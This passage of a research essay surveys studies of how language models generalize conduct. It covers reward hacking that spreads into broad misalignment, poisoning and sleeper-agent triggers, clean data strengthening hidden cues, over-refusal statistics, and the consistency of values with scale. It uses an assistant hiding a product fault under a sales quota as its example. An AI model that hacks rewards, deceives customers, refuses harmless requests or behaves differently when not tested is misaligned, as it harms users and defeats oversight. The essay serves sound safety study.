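| Unneeded code | 28% | 15% | 32% | 0% | 12% | 4% | 47% |
| Analysis that ignores the user's other needs | 12% | 91% | 39% | 63% | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Unneeded mathematics | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 8% | 24% | 13% |
| Wrongly contradicting the user | 52% | 39% | 9% | 23% | 12% | 13% | 85% |
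| Refusing a harmless request | 100% | 100% | 1% | 100% | 13% | 100% | 97% |

These figures measure how easily a determined search finds failures, and ordinary users would encounter them far less often. But the failures weren't flukes, since they usually recurred in tens of percent of answers when Murray and colleagues reworded the best prompts from each search in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version. Adding the long instructions that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models greatly reduced the failures but did not eliminate them.

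The researchers could trace causes only in Tülu 3, because its developers have released all its training data. A second tool, TURF, takes a faulty answer and finds the 1,000 training replies that most resemble it in the faulty respect. It then counts which features recur in the prompts for those replies. Tülu 3 sometimes writes code when a user asks about something else in formal language, and TURF linked this to coding datasets with unusually formal prompts. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, 85% of them in one coding dataset.

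Tülu 3 also denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Its training data has about 250 examples in which the assistant corrects a false claim about an invention, for instance that James Watt invented the airplane. The model seems to have learned to deny any claim phrased that way. Murray and colleagues tested this by training models with different numbers of such examples. Using fewer corrections of false claims, or adding examples that confirm true ones, made the error less common.

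Those 250 examples are about 0.03% of the 940,000 in the dataset. Each one is correct, so no check of individual examples would reveal the problem, which is that the dataset had no cases where the right answer to the same kind of question was yes. The record in the heater example might have a similar gap if every honest reply came from a chat where honesty did not hurt the business.

### Different conduct in chat and in agentic work

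A model's behavior can also differ between contexts within its ordinary work, not just in rare situations such as a chat about fishing. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks from the company's production training. The tasks allowed reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the task asks, for example by ending a program before the tests can check it. Once the model had learned to do this, it also became misaligned in other ways. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged safety research.

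Dubiński and colleagues then gave the model safety training with chat-like prompts. They report that this eliminated misaligned answers on chat-like tests. On agentic tasks, in which a model carries out work over many steps, as much as 70% of the original misalignment remained on some tests. The safety training changed the model's behavior mainly in the kind of situation it covered, so testing only conversations would have missed the remaining misalignment.

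More varied safety training was one remedy that worked. Inoculation prompting also worked, reducing the misalignment by 75% to 90%. Dubiński and colleagues suspect that it did better here than in their own experiments partly because the model learned from its own attempts and reasoned before answering.

Other groups have had mixed success in reproducing the broad effect. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained the open model Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that only a hack could pass them. The model became clearly more misaligned only in the runs where it learned to hack. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, tried the same with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. According to their LessWrong post, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models learned to hack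 consistently, but broad misalignment appeared only in some models and runs. The results were too uneven to show a trend with model size.

Jose and Stastny also tested whether a model's stated views predict how its behavior will generalize. Before the programming tasks, they trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. Afterwards the model praised reward hacking and defended it in debate. But after learning to hack, it became more misaligned than the models trained without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 on the researchers' scale against 0.25 to 0.36. Learning to hack should have done little harm if the model had really stopped linking hacking with bad character. Asking an assistant about its principles may therefore reveal little about what it will do in a sales chat.

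### When clean data strengthens a trigger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding many good training examples to offset a few bad ones can make things worse. They told Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German. Earlier work had found that a model can pass traits to a copy of itself through such unrelated data, but a fresh copy trained on these lists never answered in German.

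The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for the same number of steps on the 5,000 lists alone still produced no German, so the longer training was not the cause.

Misconduct followed the same pattern. Clarke and colleagues trained the model on examples of reward hacking with an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. Under that instruction, the trained model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, up from 4.3% before training. When they replaced 80% of the examples with the model's own honest answers under an ordinary instruction, the rate under the passing-grade instruction rose to 15.7%. The rate under the ordinary instruction was 4.5%, so a standard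 test would have found nothing unusual.

Their explanation is that in the bad data, a trait could belong either to the task or to the cue, because the two always occur together. Training attributes it mostly to the task, which is the more prominent of the two. Nobody sees the result in conversation, because ordinary questions don't involve that task. Clean examples include the task without the trait, which leaves the cue as the only explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model. The share of the trait that appears in a chat with the cue is

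*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*_p + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*_c))

where *n*_p is the number of bad examples, *n*_c is the number of clean ones, and *q* is how closely the clean tasks resemble the bad ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent the pull of the model's original conduct, as if training also included *a* ordinary examples with only the task and *c* with only the cue. Clarke and colleagues use *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 bad examples, *L* is then 3% without clean data, 63% with 5,000 clean examples of the same task and 76% with 100,000. If the clean examples are unrelated (*q* = 0), it stays at 3% however many there are.

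Unrelated data helped a little in some cases, and one model learned German from 50,000 or more bad lists without any clean data, which the formula doesn't explain. Apart from a small image classifier, the experiments used only models with four and eight billion parameters, so the effect may differ in much larger ones.

In the description-length calculation for the sales quota, honest replies outside quota chats made no difference. Work by Clarke and colleagues suggests they can do harm. If a few hundred quota chats contain dishonest replies, 100,000 honest replies from otherwise similar chats would help a model learn to link dishonesty to the quota. Honest replies in chats that mention a quota would weaken that link.

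### Good examples that mislead

A model can also apply a lesson too widely. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on 1,000 examples of good conduct that suited its setting. One set of examples recommended that researchers keep and share their data so that others could check their work. The models then tended to recommend keeping or sharing data when this would violate app users' privacy.

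This training raised the models' rate of misaligned answers to the privacy questions from between 0.2% and 2.4% to between 11.9% and 31.2%. Another set dealt with selecting farm animals by sex, which is normal in breeding. It raised the rate of misaligned answers about equality between men and women from at most 3.4% to between 29.2% and 51.1%.

The damage mostly stayed within the matching subject. Training on data sharing hardly affected answers about equality, and scores on general misalignment tests changed little. Adding general safety examples, even four times as many as the original training examples, didn't reliably help, but adding good examples about users' privacy did. Bakman and colleagues found that, before any fine-tuning, the models represented the research questions and the privacy questions very similarly. Fine-tuning on the research questions therefore changed the models'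 activity on the privacy questions too.

The models had learned a rule that covers new cases, but its boundaries were not where a person would put them, which is the difficulty with a patchwork of local rules. A model may represent research data and app users' data as the same thing, though a person would consider them quite different.

The four models had between three and eight billion parameters. Of the two Qwen models, the smaller was worse on equality (34.4% against 29.2%) and the larger was worse on privacy (15.3% against 11.9%). This shows no consistent trend with size, but a twofold range in size would be unlikely to reveal one.

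### Blocking the broad effect while keeping the narrow one

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models need to prevent a narrow task from changing how a model behaves elsewhere. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared several ways to do this. They fine-tuned models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on insecure code or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. They wanted a defense that would let the models learn the narrow task, harmful or not, without misbehaving on general questions.

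The best method tested adds 5% more data, chosen from a collection of ordinary helpful replies. It favors replies that are likely under the original model but unlikely under deliberately misaligned copies, and leaves out refusals. In the smaller model, it cut misaligned answers to general questions by 94% on average.

| Harmful training data | Model size | General questions, no defense | General questions, with defense | Same subject, no defense | Same subject, with defense |
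|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7 billion | 4.0% | 0.3% | 51.6% | 52.8% |
| Code | 32 billion | 4.2% | 0.3% | 56.7% | 54.6% |
| Legal | 7 billion | 25.3% | 0.8% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Legal | 32 billion | 40.8% | 4.0% | 31.3% | 27.2% |
| Medical | 7 billion | 19.8% | 1.5% | 51.7% | 52.4% |
| Medical | 32 billion | 35.4% | 7.9% | 64.3% | 59.2% |
| Security | 7 billion | 26.3% | 1.3% | 16.8% | 18.2% |
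| Security | 32 billion | 40.8% | 5.7% | 25.3% | 22.0% |

The models continued to give harmful advice in the subject they were trained on and largely stopped giving it elsewhere. A few hundred other examples in the same training run can therefore turn a broad change in behavior into a narrow one. The harmful examples and the model's size do not alone determine how broadly the model learns.

Dubiński and colleagues note that this method is a form of data mixing, which in their experiments hid misalignment from ordinary tests instead of removing it. A low rate of misaligned answers to general questions may therefore mean that the model has a conditional policy triggered by a cue those questions didn't contain.

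Without a defense, the larger model was more misaligned than the smaller one on general questions in all four subjects, though only slightly for code. The defense also left more of the misconduct in place in the larger model. With 50% extra data instead of 5%, the defense worked much better in the larger model too. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

### Experiments that varied model size

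Schreiber and Goldstein found that emergent misalignment tended to be more severe in larger models, the opposite of what we would expect if larger models used their extra capacity to keep lessons separate. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and the severity of the misalignment was 0.67. Only the two largest instruction-trained open models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became broadly misaligned in both of their training runs.

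The threshold Schreiber and Goldstein suggest, around 200 billion parameters, probably applies only to insecure code. The seven-billion-parameter model in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments gave misaligned answers to 20% to 26% of general questions after training on harmful advice. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice, all 12 models they tested became misaligned, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. The models also come from different developers and differ in far more than size, and those that started out better aligned worsened more.

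Emergent misalignment often appeared only after the model had learned the narrow task. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure coding task by step 8 of about 40, before its general conduct changed significantly. The timing resembles grokking, although the generalization here is undesirable. Schreiber and Goldstein could usually avoid emergent misalignment from code by stopping training early. Early stopping didn't work for the medical advice, where general misconduct appeared well before the models had learned the task.

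Model size made less difference to accidental cues. The 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Tülu 3 were post-trained on the same example replies. Murray and colleagues measured three learned cues in each version, including a tendency to answer very briefly in Malay or Indonesian. All three versions had clearly learned the cues. The smallest followed them most consistently, but there was no steady trend with size.

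Researchers have also varied model size in pretraining experiments on triggers planted by an attacker. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The effect was no weaker in the largest models, even though they had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

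Models with a few billion parameters learned narrow triggers in many of these experiments, so context-specific behavior doesn't require enormous capacity. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) found that triggers can survive several kinds of safety training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that triggers planted in pretraining survived ordinary post-training in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and it suggests that larger models may retain such rare associations better. On ordinary requests without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the harmful output in at most 0.06% of cases, so testing their normal abilities did not reveal the trigger.

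## Whether conduct becomes more consistent as models grow

Small models can learn narrow triggers, but larger ones might learn more of them because they have room for more separate rules. Researchers have compared the consistency of many language models of different sizes, and the results depend heavily on how they define it.

If consistent conduct comes from scarce capacity, larger models should be less consistent than smaller ones. If it comes from a simplicity bias that doesn't require scarce capacity, larger models should be at least as consistent, and more consistent if Wilson is right that the bias grows with scale. Greater capability could also make larger models more consistent, because a model that understands a question well is less likely to answer it erratically.

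The scarcity view's prediction about model size is less definite than it seems. Even in a model with one billion parameters, 6,000 fine-tuning examples of 500 tokens each would fill only about 0.17% of the capacity. Nearly every model in these comparisons may therefore have plenty of room for conduct, unless pretraining has already used it. Finding that consistency does not change with size would be only weak evidence against the scarcity view.

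### Repeat variation and context variation

Suppose a developer asks the assistant about the heater's safety 100 times in an ordinary support chat, then 100 times in a sales chat with a quota. An assistant with the quota exception discloses the fault every time in the support chat and never in the sales chat. It has no repeat variation (differences when the same question is asked again) but a great deal of context variation (differences when the situation around the question changes). An assistant that discloses the fault 90% of the time in both chats has repeat variation but no context variation.

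The argument from capacity concerns consistency across different contexts, since either a lookup table or a general rule could produce the same answer to a repeated question. Rewording a question falls between repeating it and changing its context. Wording can act as a cue, although most researchers treat a reworded question as the same question. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 rejects correct sums only in some phrasings.

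*PTCBENCH* (2026) reports that language models gave nearly the same answers when they took a personality test five times under neutral conditions, but their scores shifted when the prompt placed them in a particular location or described an event. The shifts were modest for the models themselves and much larger for some agent systems built on them. In one such system, AutoGen, the conscientiousness score fell by almost 20 points in several locations.

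### Asking the same question again

The evidence that larger models are more consistent is strongest for variation between repeats of the same question. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) gave open models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters two personality questionnaires, which asked them to rate statements from 1 to 5. They asked the questions one after another in 250 random orders, with the models set to choose the most likely answer each time. Larger models' ratings of a given statement depended less on the order.

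The ratings of models with more than 400 billion parameters still had a standard deviation above 0.3. A model that answered 4 nine times out of ten and 5 the other time would have a standard deviation of 0.3. Tosato and colleagues take this as a sign that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behavior, but that seems too strong a conclusion to draw from such small variation on a questionnaire. In the same study, rewording the statements caused more variation than reordering them in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, while the 19 smaller models showed no significant difference. Larger models may respond to subtle differences in wording that smaller ones ignore, though four models are too few to be sure.

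*Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of psychological tests for language models, describes a comparison of Google's Flan-PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, which shared a training configuration. The larger models gave more reliable answers to personality tests. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that larger models also drift less from an assigned character over a long dialogue, although the largest still drift.

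Other tests find no such trend. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how firmly 12 models held beliefs about city locations, medicines and word meanings. Neither the number of parameters nor the number of layers consistently predicted stability, and models of the same size could differ substantially. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found no pattern by size within three model families, one of which ranged from 8 to 235 billion parameters.

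### Whether errors are steady or scattered

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied variation across repeated attempts only in a model's errors. A model can fail by making the same mistake every time or by giving a different answer on each attempt. They asked which kind of failure becomes more common as models grow, because a model that steadily pursues a wrong goal poses a different danger from one that behaves erratically.

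Their method splits a model's error in two:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the correct one, and variance is how much its individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance summed over all questions, divided by the total error summed over the same questions. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if all its error comes from scatter.

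For example, an answer to the heater question can be scored 1 if the assistant discloses the fault and 0 if it doesn't, with squared error as the loss.

| How often the assistant discloses the fault | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Half the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 90% of the time | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 90% |

The most honest of the three assistants has the highest error-incoherence. This measure can rise because a model has stopped making consistent mistakes but still makes a few occasional ones, so a rise doesn't by itself mean that conduct has become more erratic. Hägele and colleagues mostly use a version for probabilities over several possible answers, but the same caution applies.

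The researchers tested Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. Each model answered every question at least 30 times, with different worked examples in the prompt. They grouped the questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest model reasoned about each one. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their error-incoherence also fell on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though this trend is noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate with size in all the groups, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions, so it made up a larger share of the remaining error.

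Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did. Qwen3 models of all sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence when they reasoned for the same length. Even on a single question, answers that followed longer-than-usual reasoning varied more than the others, though their accuracy was almost the same.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when very capable AI systems fail at hard tasks, the failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. This is somewhat reassuring about models with a coherent bad disposition, but not about models that misbehave only under certain conditions. An assistant that lies in every quota chat makes the same mistake each time, so all of its error there is bias. The tasks they studied also had training objectives they considered sound. They worry that if the objective is faulty, bias would dominate as models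 improve, and a training set with dishonest replies in its quota chats has that fault.

### Choices that fit together

Consistency can also mean that a model's answers to different questions agree with one another. The best-known evidence that this agreement increases with model size comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They usually asked each question ten times with the options in each order, because some models tend to pick whichever option comes first, and others whichever comes second.

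The researchers then tried to summarize each model's choices with a utility function, which gives every outcome a score. In their version, the score varies a little from one occasion to the next, with an average *μ* and a variance *σ*². The probability of choosing outcome *x* over outcome *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*_x − *μ*_y) / √(*σ*_x² + *σ*_y²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If a kayak has an average score of 1 and ten dollars has 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the kayak about 84% of the time. If the scores predict choices that the researchers left out of the calculation, the model's preferences have a common structure.

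The fit improved steadily from the weakest models to the strongest. Cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* but *z* to *x*, also became rarer. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, while the largest models produced them in fewer than 1%. Stronger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest score more than 60% of the time.

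Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so storing an independent choice for each pair would take 124,750 bits. A ranking of the outcomes takes about 3,800 bits and determines every choice. All the models had ample capacity to store the choices separately, but the stronger models' choices looked much more like a ranking. This is what one would expect from a preference for short descriptions. If models compressed only because capacity was scarce, the stronger models' choices should have looked less like a ranking.

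But Mazeika and colleagues mostly plot their results against accuracy on MMLU instead of parameter count, so the trend is in ability rather than size. MMLU is the general knowledge test that Hägele and colleagues also used. A weak model may choose inconsistently because it doesn't understand what the outcomes involve. If so, the improvement reflects better understanding rather than a change in how the model stores its preferences. The utilities of stronger models also became more alike across developers. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the cause, and capacity is scarce in pretraining.

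### Making an option better

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubted that a well-fitting utility function shows much, since philosophers have long pointed out that such functions are easy to fit to a fixed set of choices. They test whether preferences extend sensibly to new cases. For example, if a model prefers a working generator to a kayak, it should also prefer an excellent generator to the kayak.

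The researchers took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write a "ladder" for each, made up of seven versions ordered from least to most desirable, with the original in the middle. GPT-5.5 then checked the ladders. The researchers kept a ladder only if, among other tests, GPT-5.5 picked the better version in at least 95% of comparisons within it. That left 100 ladders.

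Each model compared all seven rungs of every ladder with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, 20 times for each pair. A ladder and an outside statement together give a curve of seven win rates, one for each rung. The curve passes the main test, strict monotonicity, if the win rate never falls as the rungs improve. Each model produced 3,000 curves.

The table gives the results for the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The trends column gives the share of curves in which a statistical test found that the model's choices followed the order of the rungs.

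| Model | Reasoning | Curves that never fall | Curves with a significant trend | Better rung chosen within a ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | Off | 25.3% | 86.1% | 95.8% |
| Mini | Off | 54.1% | 82.3% | 98.4% |
| Standard | Off | 41.3% | 77.2% | 99.0% |
| Nano | On | 58.2% | 76.8% | 98.5% |
| Mini | On | 74.3% | 70.0% | 99.2% |
| Standard | On | 58.6% | 66.3% | 99.4% |

GPT-5.4 Mini outscored the larger Standard model both with and without reasoning. Reasoning mattered more than size, and the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it. Scores did not follow size among other developers' models either. Without reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.0% and a three-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 58.2%, both higher than any GPT-5.4 model.

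The models nearly always picked the better rung in a direct comparison. Their failures came when they compared the rungs with something else.

The main test is strict because a single dip in any of a curve's six steps fails it. If each step had an independent 10% chance of a dip, only 53% of curves would pass. Under the same independence assumption, Mini without reasoning dipped at about one step in ten and Nano at about one in five. Most curves rose overall, even for models that often failed the test.

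The test also has a weakness in the other direction, because a flat curve passes it. If a model chooses the ladder statement every time on all seven rungs, its win rate never falls. With reasoning, the share of curves that never fall rose at all three sizes, but the share with a trend dropped. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score for strict monotonicity (80.1%) and the lowest for trends (58.0%), and Ajayi and colleagues note that its curves were unusually flat. Some of the gain from reasoning may therefore come from models settling firmly on one side at every rung, which means the score partly measures decisiveness. Settling this way need not be a fault, since a model that would always rather save a life than receive a generator shouldn't care how good the generator is.

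Agreement also varied by subject. With reasoning on, an average of 89% of curves about life and species passed, compared with 39% of those about personal freedom. Only four ladders covered the first subject and three the second, so the gap is uncertain. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text, which would make their values inconsistent where people disagree most.

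### Changing the task around the question

Neither of these preference studies varied the situation much. Mazeika and colleagues did check whether preferences stayed the same when the question was translated, contained typing errors or followed long logs of software work. The preferences changed little, but the checks covered only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and the logs were unrelated to the choice.

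In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) instead varied the task, asking five models to make the same choices while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script, or with no task at all. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on traits such as "better vibes" and life expectancy. In another, they chose between 50 outcomes of the kind Mazeika and colleagues used, and the researchers fitted utilities separately for each task.

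The rankings of outcomes from different tasks were similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, but details such as the exchange rates between outcomes varied a good deal. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. A rate would vary by about that much if a model valued saving 100 dogs twice as much as receiving some sum of money in one task and five times as much in another.

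| Model | Country comparisons that differed between tasks | Outcome ranks that differed significantly | Average change in rank, out of 50 places | Typical change in exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 15 of 60 | 12.0% | 2.7 | 1.69 times |
| Llama, 70 billion | 22 of 60 | 17.4% | 1.5 | 2.15 times |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 21 of 60 | 29.4% | 3.0 | 2.33 times |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 of 60 | 17.6% | 2.9 | 2.49 times |
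| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 of 60 | 33.0% | 2.6 | 3.68 times |

Trhlik and colleagues observe that sensitivity to context seems to increase with capability, with the smallest model the least sensitive and Claude the most. This looks like the best evidence for the scarcity view in any of these studies, but the average change in rank shows no such pattern. Ranks moved by an average of 1.5 places in the larger Llama model and 2.7 in the smaller one, yet a greater share of the larger model's changes were statistically significant. A test detects small shifts more easily in a model whose answers vary less when a prompt is repeated, so such a model can look more sensitive to context even when its shifts are smaller.

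The exchange rates are also inconclusive. The typical change was greater in the larger Llama model, but the extreme changes were greater in the smaller one. Among the 10% of pairs whose rates changed the most, the highest rate was at least 21 times the lowest in the smaller model and at least 5.4 times the lowest in the larger.

The evidence comparing the two kinds of variation is firmer. In the larger Llama, changing the task altered 22 of 60 country comparisons. Rewording the question altered 3 of 30, and changing how randomly the model picks its words altered 8 of 150, about as many as chance would produce. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a more worrying example. In six of seven world regions, it ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death when it was writing a school essay. It did so in no region in the news, Reddit and no-task settings.

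A model can vary like this and still follow a broad rule. "Write what suits the publication" is a short rule that covers new cases, and it produces different opinions on Reddit and in a school essay. Trhlik and colleagues didn't try to separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in its estimate of what the user wants. This difference matters little to the customer with the faulty heater, because a model that gives the usual sales-chat reply is following a general rule and still gives the wrong answer.

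Small models can also look steady because they barely distinguish between values, which leaves little for a change of context to rearrange. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly 44 models leaned toward ten basic human values, such as security, tradition and achievement. Within a model family, the larger models clearly favored some values over others, while the smaller ones gave every value much the same score.

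The length of a reply alone can change which values a model expresses. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) gave models everyday dilemmas, such as whether to make a health problem public, which sets honesty and courage against privacy. They inferred each model's values from its choices in short answers, then asked for 5, 10 or 20 arguments in order of importance and inferred the values again from that order. The two sets of values correlated only weakly. A model that chooses honesty in a short answer may therefore not put honesty first in a long one, although the order of arguments is a rather indirect sign of what a model would do. All the models had seven to nine billion parameters, so the study doesn't show whether larger models are more consistent.

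### What else changes with size

Models that differ in size usually differ in other ways too, and some of these differences could produce or hide a trend in consistency.

The sizes of many models are unknown. OpenAI doesn't publish parameter counts for the GPT-5.4 family and Anthropic doesn't publish them for Claude, so researchers have to judge size from product names, prices or test scores. Test scores are a poor guide to size, since training methods have improved so much that a new small model can outperform an old large one.

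A more capable model can also score as less consistent. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) found that a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters was less stable on some measures than one with 7 billion when the researchers varied the prompts and the characters the models played. The likely reason is that the larger model gained more from reasoning step by step, so its accuracy differed more between prompts that asked for an explanation and prompts that did not.

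Small models may get some of their consistency from larger ones, because developers often train them on a larger model's outputs, a method called distillation. If GPT-5.4 Mini was trained this way, its score would be weak evidence of what a network of that size learns by itself. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that distillation may even produce a model with more coherent values than the one it copies. The smaller model might, for example, be trained mostly on the larger model's typical answers and few of its odd ones, but nobody has tested this on the GPT-5.4 family.

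Post-training has a large effect on consistency at a fixed model size. In the ladder test, with reasoning off, GLM-4.5 scored 10.1% before post-training and 79.5% after it, a larger gap than between any two sizes of GPT-5.4. Post-training may not explain the whole gap, because the researchers scored the earlier version from its probabilities instead of its answers, which makes tiny dips more likely to count. Nair and Wang also found that post-trained models were more consistent than their base versions, though only modestly. If developers spend more effort on post-training their largest models, those models will look more consistent for a reason unrelated to capacity.

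Some developers and researchers now train for consistency directly. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues list several methods that teach a model to behave the same way when two prompts differ only in an irrelevant detail. They expect both scale and such training to make models more coherent, but add that consistency training can reinforce harmful traits as well as good ones. Ajayi and colleagues propose using their ladders as a reward signal. A model that passes a consistency test after training on similar tests may still be inconsistent under kinds of variation that the training left out.

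Of these confounds, extra post-training and consistency training would make large models look more consistent, while distillation would do the same for small ones. The mixed results could therefore hide a real effect of size in either direction.

### Whether any study isolates capacity

None of these studies isolates the effect of capacity on conduct. A study that did would need to vary only a model's capacity for storing conduct, keeping training data and general ability the same, and then measure how much its conduct varies with context in situations the training didn't cover.

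Hägele and colleagues came closest to varying size alone, but in a toy experiment that did not test conduct. They trained transformers of several sizes to imitate a simple program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks ended up closer to that point. Bias fell much faster than variance as size increased, so the networks improved more at heading for the right place than at getting there reliably. The result bears on variation between repeated attempts, but every network had one goal and one kind of situation, so nothing in the task would have led them to develop exceptions.

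The Flan-PaLM comparison kept the training configuration the same and concerned something like conduct. But the larger models were also more capable, and the measure was reliability on a personality test. For context variation, the study closest to a controlled comparison is Murray and colleagues' work on accidental cues in three sizes of Tülu 3, which found no steady trend with size. Those three models were built on different pretrained networks, so a difference in ability could have cancelled a difference caused by capacity.

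Adapters offer a way around this problem. Researchers could attach adapters of different sizes to copies of one pretrained model and train them all on the same honest replies, with a few dishonest ones in quota chats. This would vary the capacity for new conduct while keeping the model's general ability the same. If limited capacity matters, the smallest adapters should be the least likely to learn the quota exception. The result would apply only to conduct learned after pretraining, and even the smallest adapter might have room to link a quota to a character the model already knows.

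## Tests that separate memorized from general behavior

Training adapters of different sizes would show how capacity affects behavior, but a developer with one finished assistant needs to know whether that assistant learned general rules or memorized replies. If the model is large enough to store a table of 10,000 replies, its size can't rule out memorization. The developer has to look for evidence in the assistant's behavior in new situations, its training examples, or its weights.

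### New situations and the rule of three

A table covers only the situations it lists, so the obvious test is to try others. Suppose the developer draws 3,000 new situations at random from those that customers bring to the assistant, and it never deceives anyone. If the assistant lied in a fraction *p* of all such situations, the chance of 3,000 clean results would be

(1 − *p*)^3,000

If the model lies at a rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no lies in 3,000 tests is about 5% when *p* is 0.1%, and less when *p* is higher. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because *n* tests without a failure put the upper limit at about 3/*n*. One lie among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

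If a lie would have been easy or useful in many of the new situations, this result is strong evidence against a table. But like Shieber's random tests, it gives little assurance about rare cases. If one chat in 10,000 has a quota, an assistant that lies in every such chat would still pass all 3,000 tests about 74% of the time. The developer's limit of 0.1% would still be correct, because it applies to the whole mix of situations and not to quota chats alone.

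Testing 3,000 chats involving quotas would answer the question for quotas. Testing 1,000 suspected cues the same way would take three million tests, and testing every pair of those cues would take about 1.5 billion. Cue-matched prompts and automated searches such as SURF can suggest which cues to try, but the limit established by testing does not apply to a cue that never came up in the tests.

The situations also have to be independent of each other and new to the model. Asking 30 questions 100 times each gives 3,000 answers but covers only 30 situations, and 30 situations without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 10%. Newness is hard to guarantee for a language model. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that developers can't reasonably keep test questions out of trillions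 of tokens of training text. Reworded copies of test questions can also affect a model's results, and filters that look for matching text miss them.

### Tracing replies to training examples

Ruis and colleagues avoided this problem by examining which training documents a model's answers depend on. A memorized reply should depend on one example or a few close copies of it. If a rule produced the reply, many different examples should have contributed, and the same examples should also influence other replies the rule covers.

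Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate this dependence. They approximate how much more likely a reply would become if developers added one more copy of a training example. Retraining the model for every example would take far too long, so researchers calculate a score from the finished model:

influence = −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*

Here *f* is the logarithm of the reply's probability and *L* is the model's error on the training example. The symbol ∇ means the rate at which *f* or *L* changes with each weight. The score is positive if the weight changes that reduce the error on the example also make the reply more likely. *H* describes how steeply the average training error rises as the weights move in each direction, and dividing by it discounts changes that would sharply raise the error on the rest of the data. A score of 1 means the extra copy would make the reply about 2.7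 times as likely.

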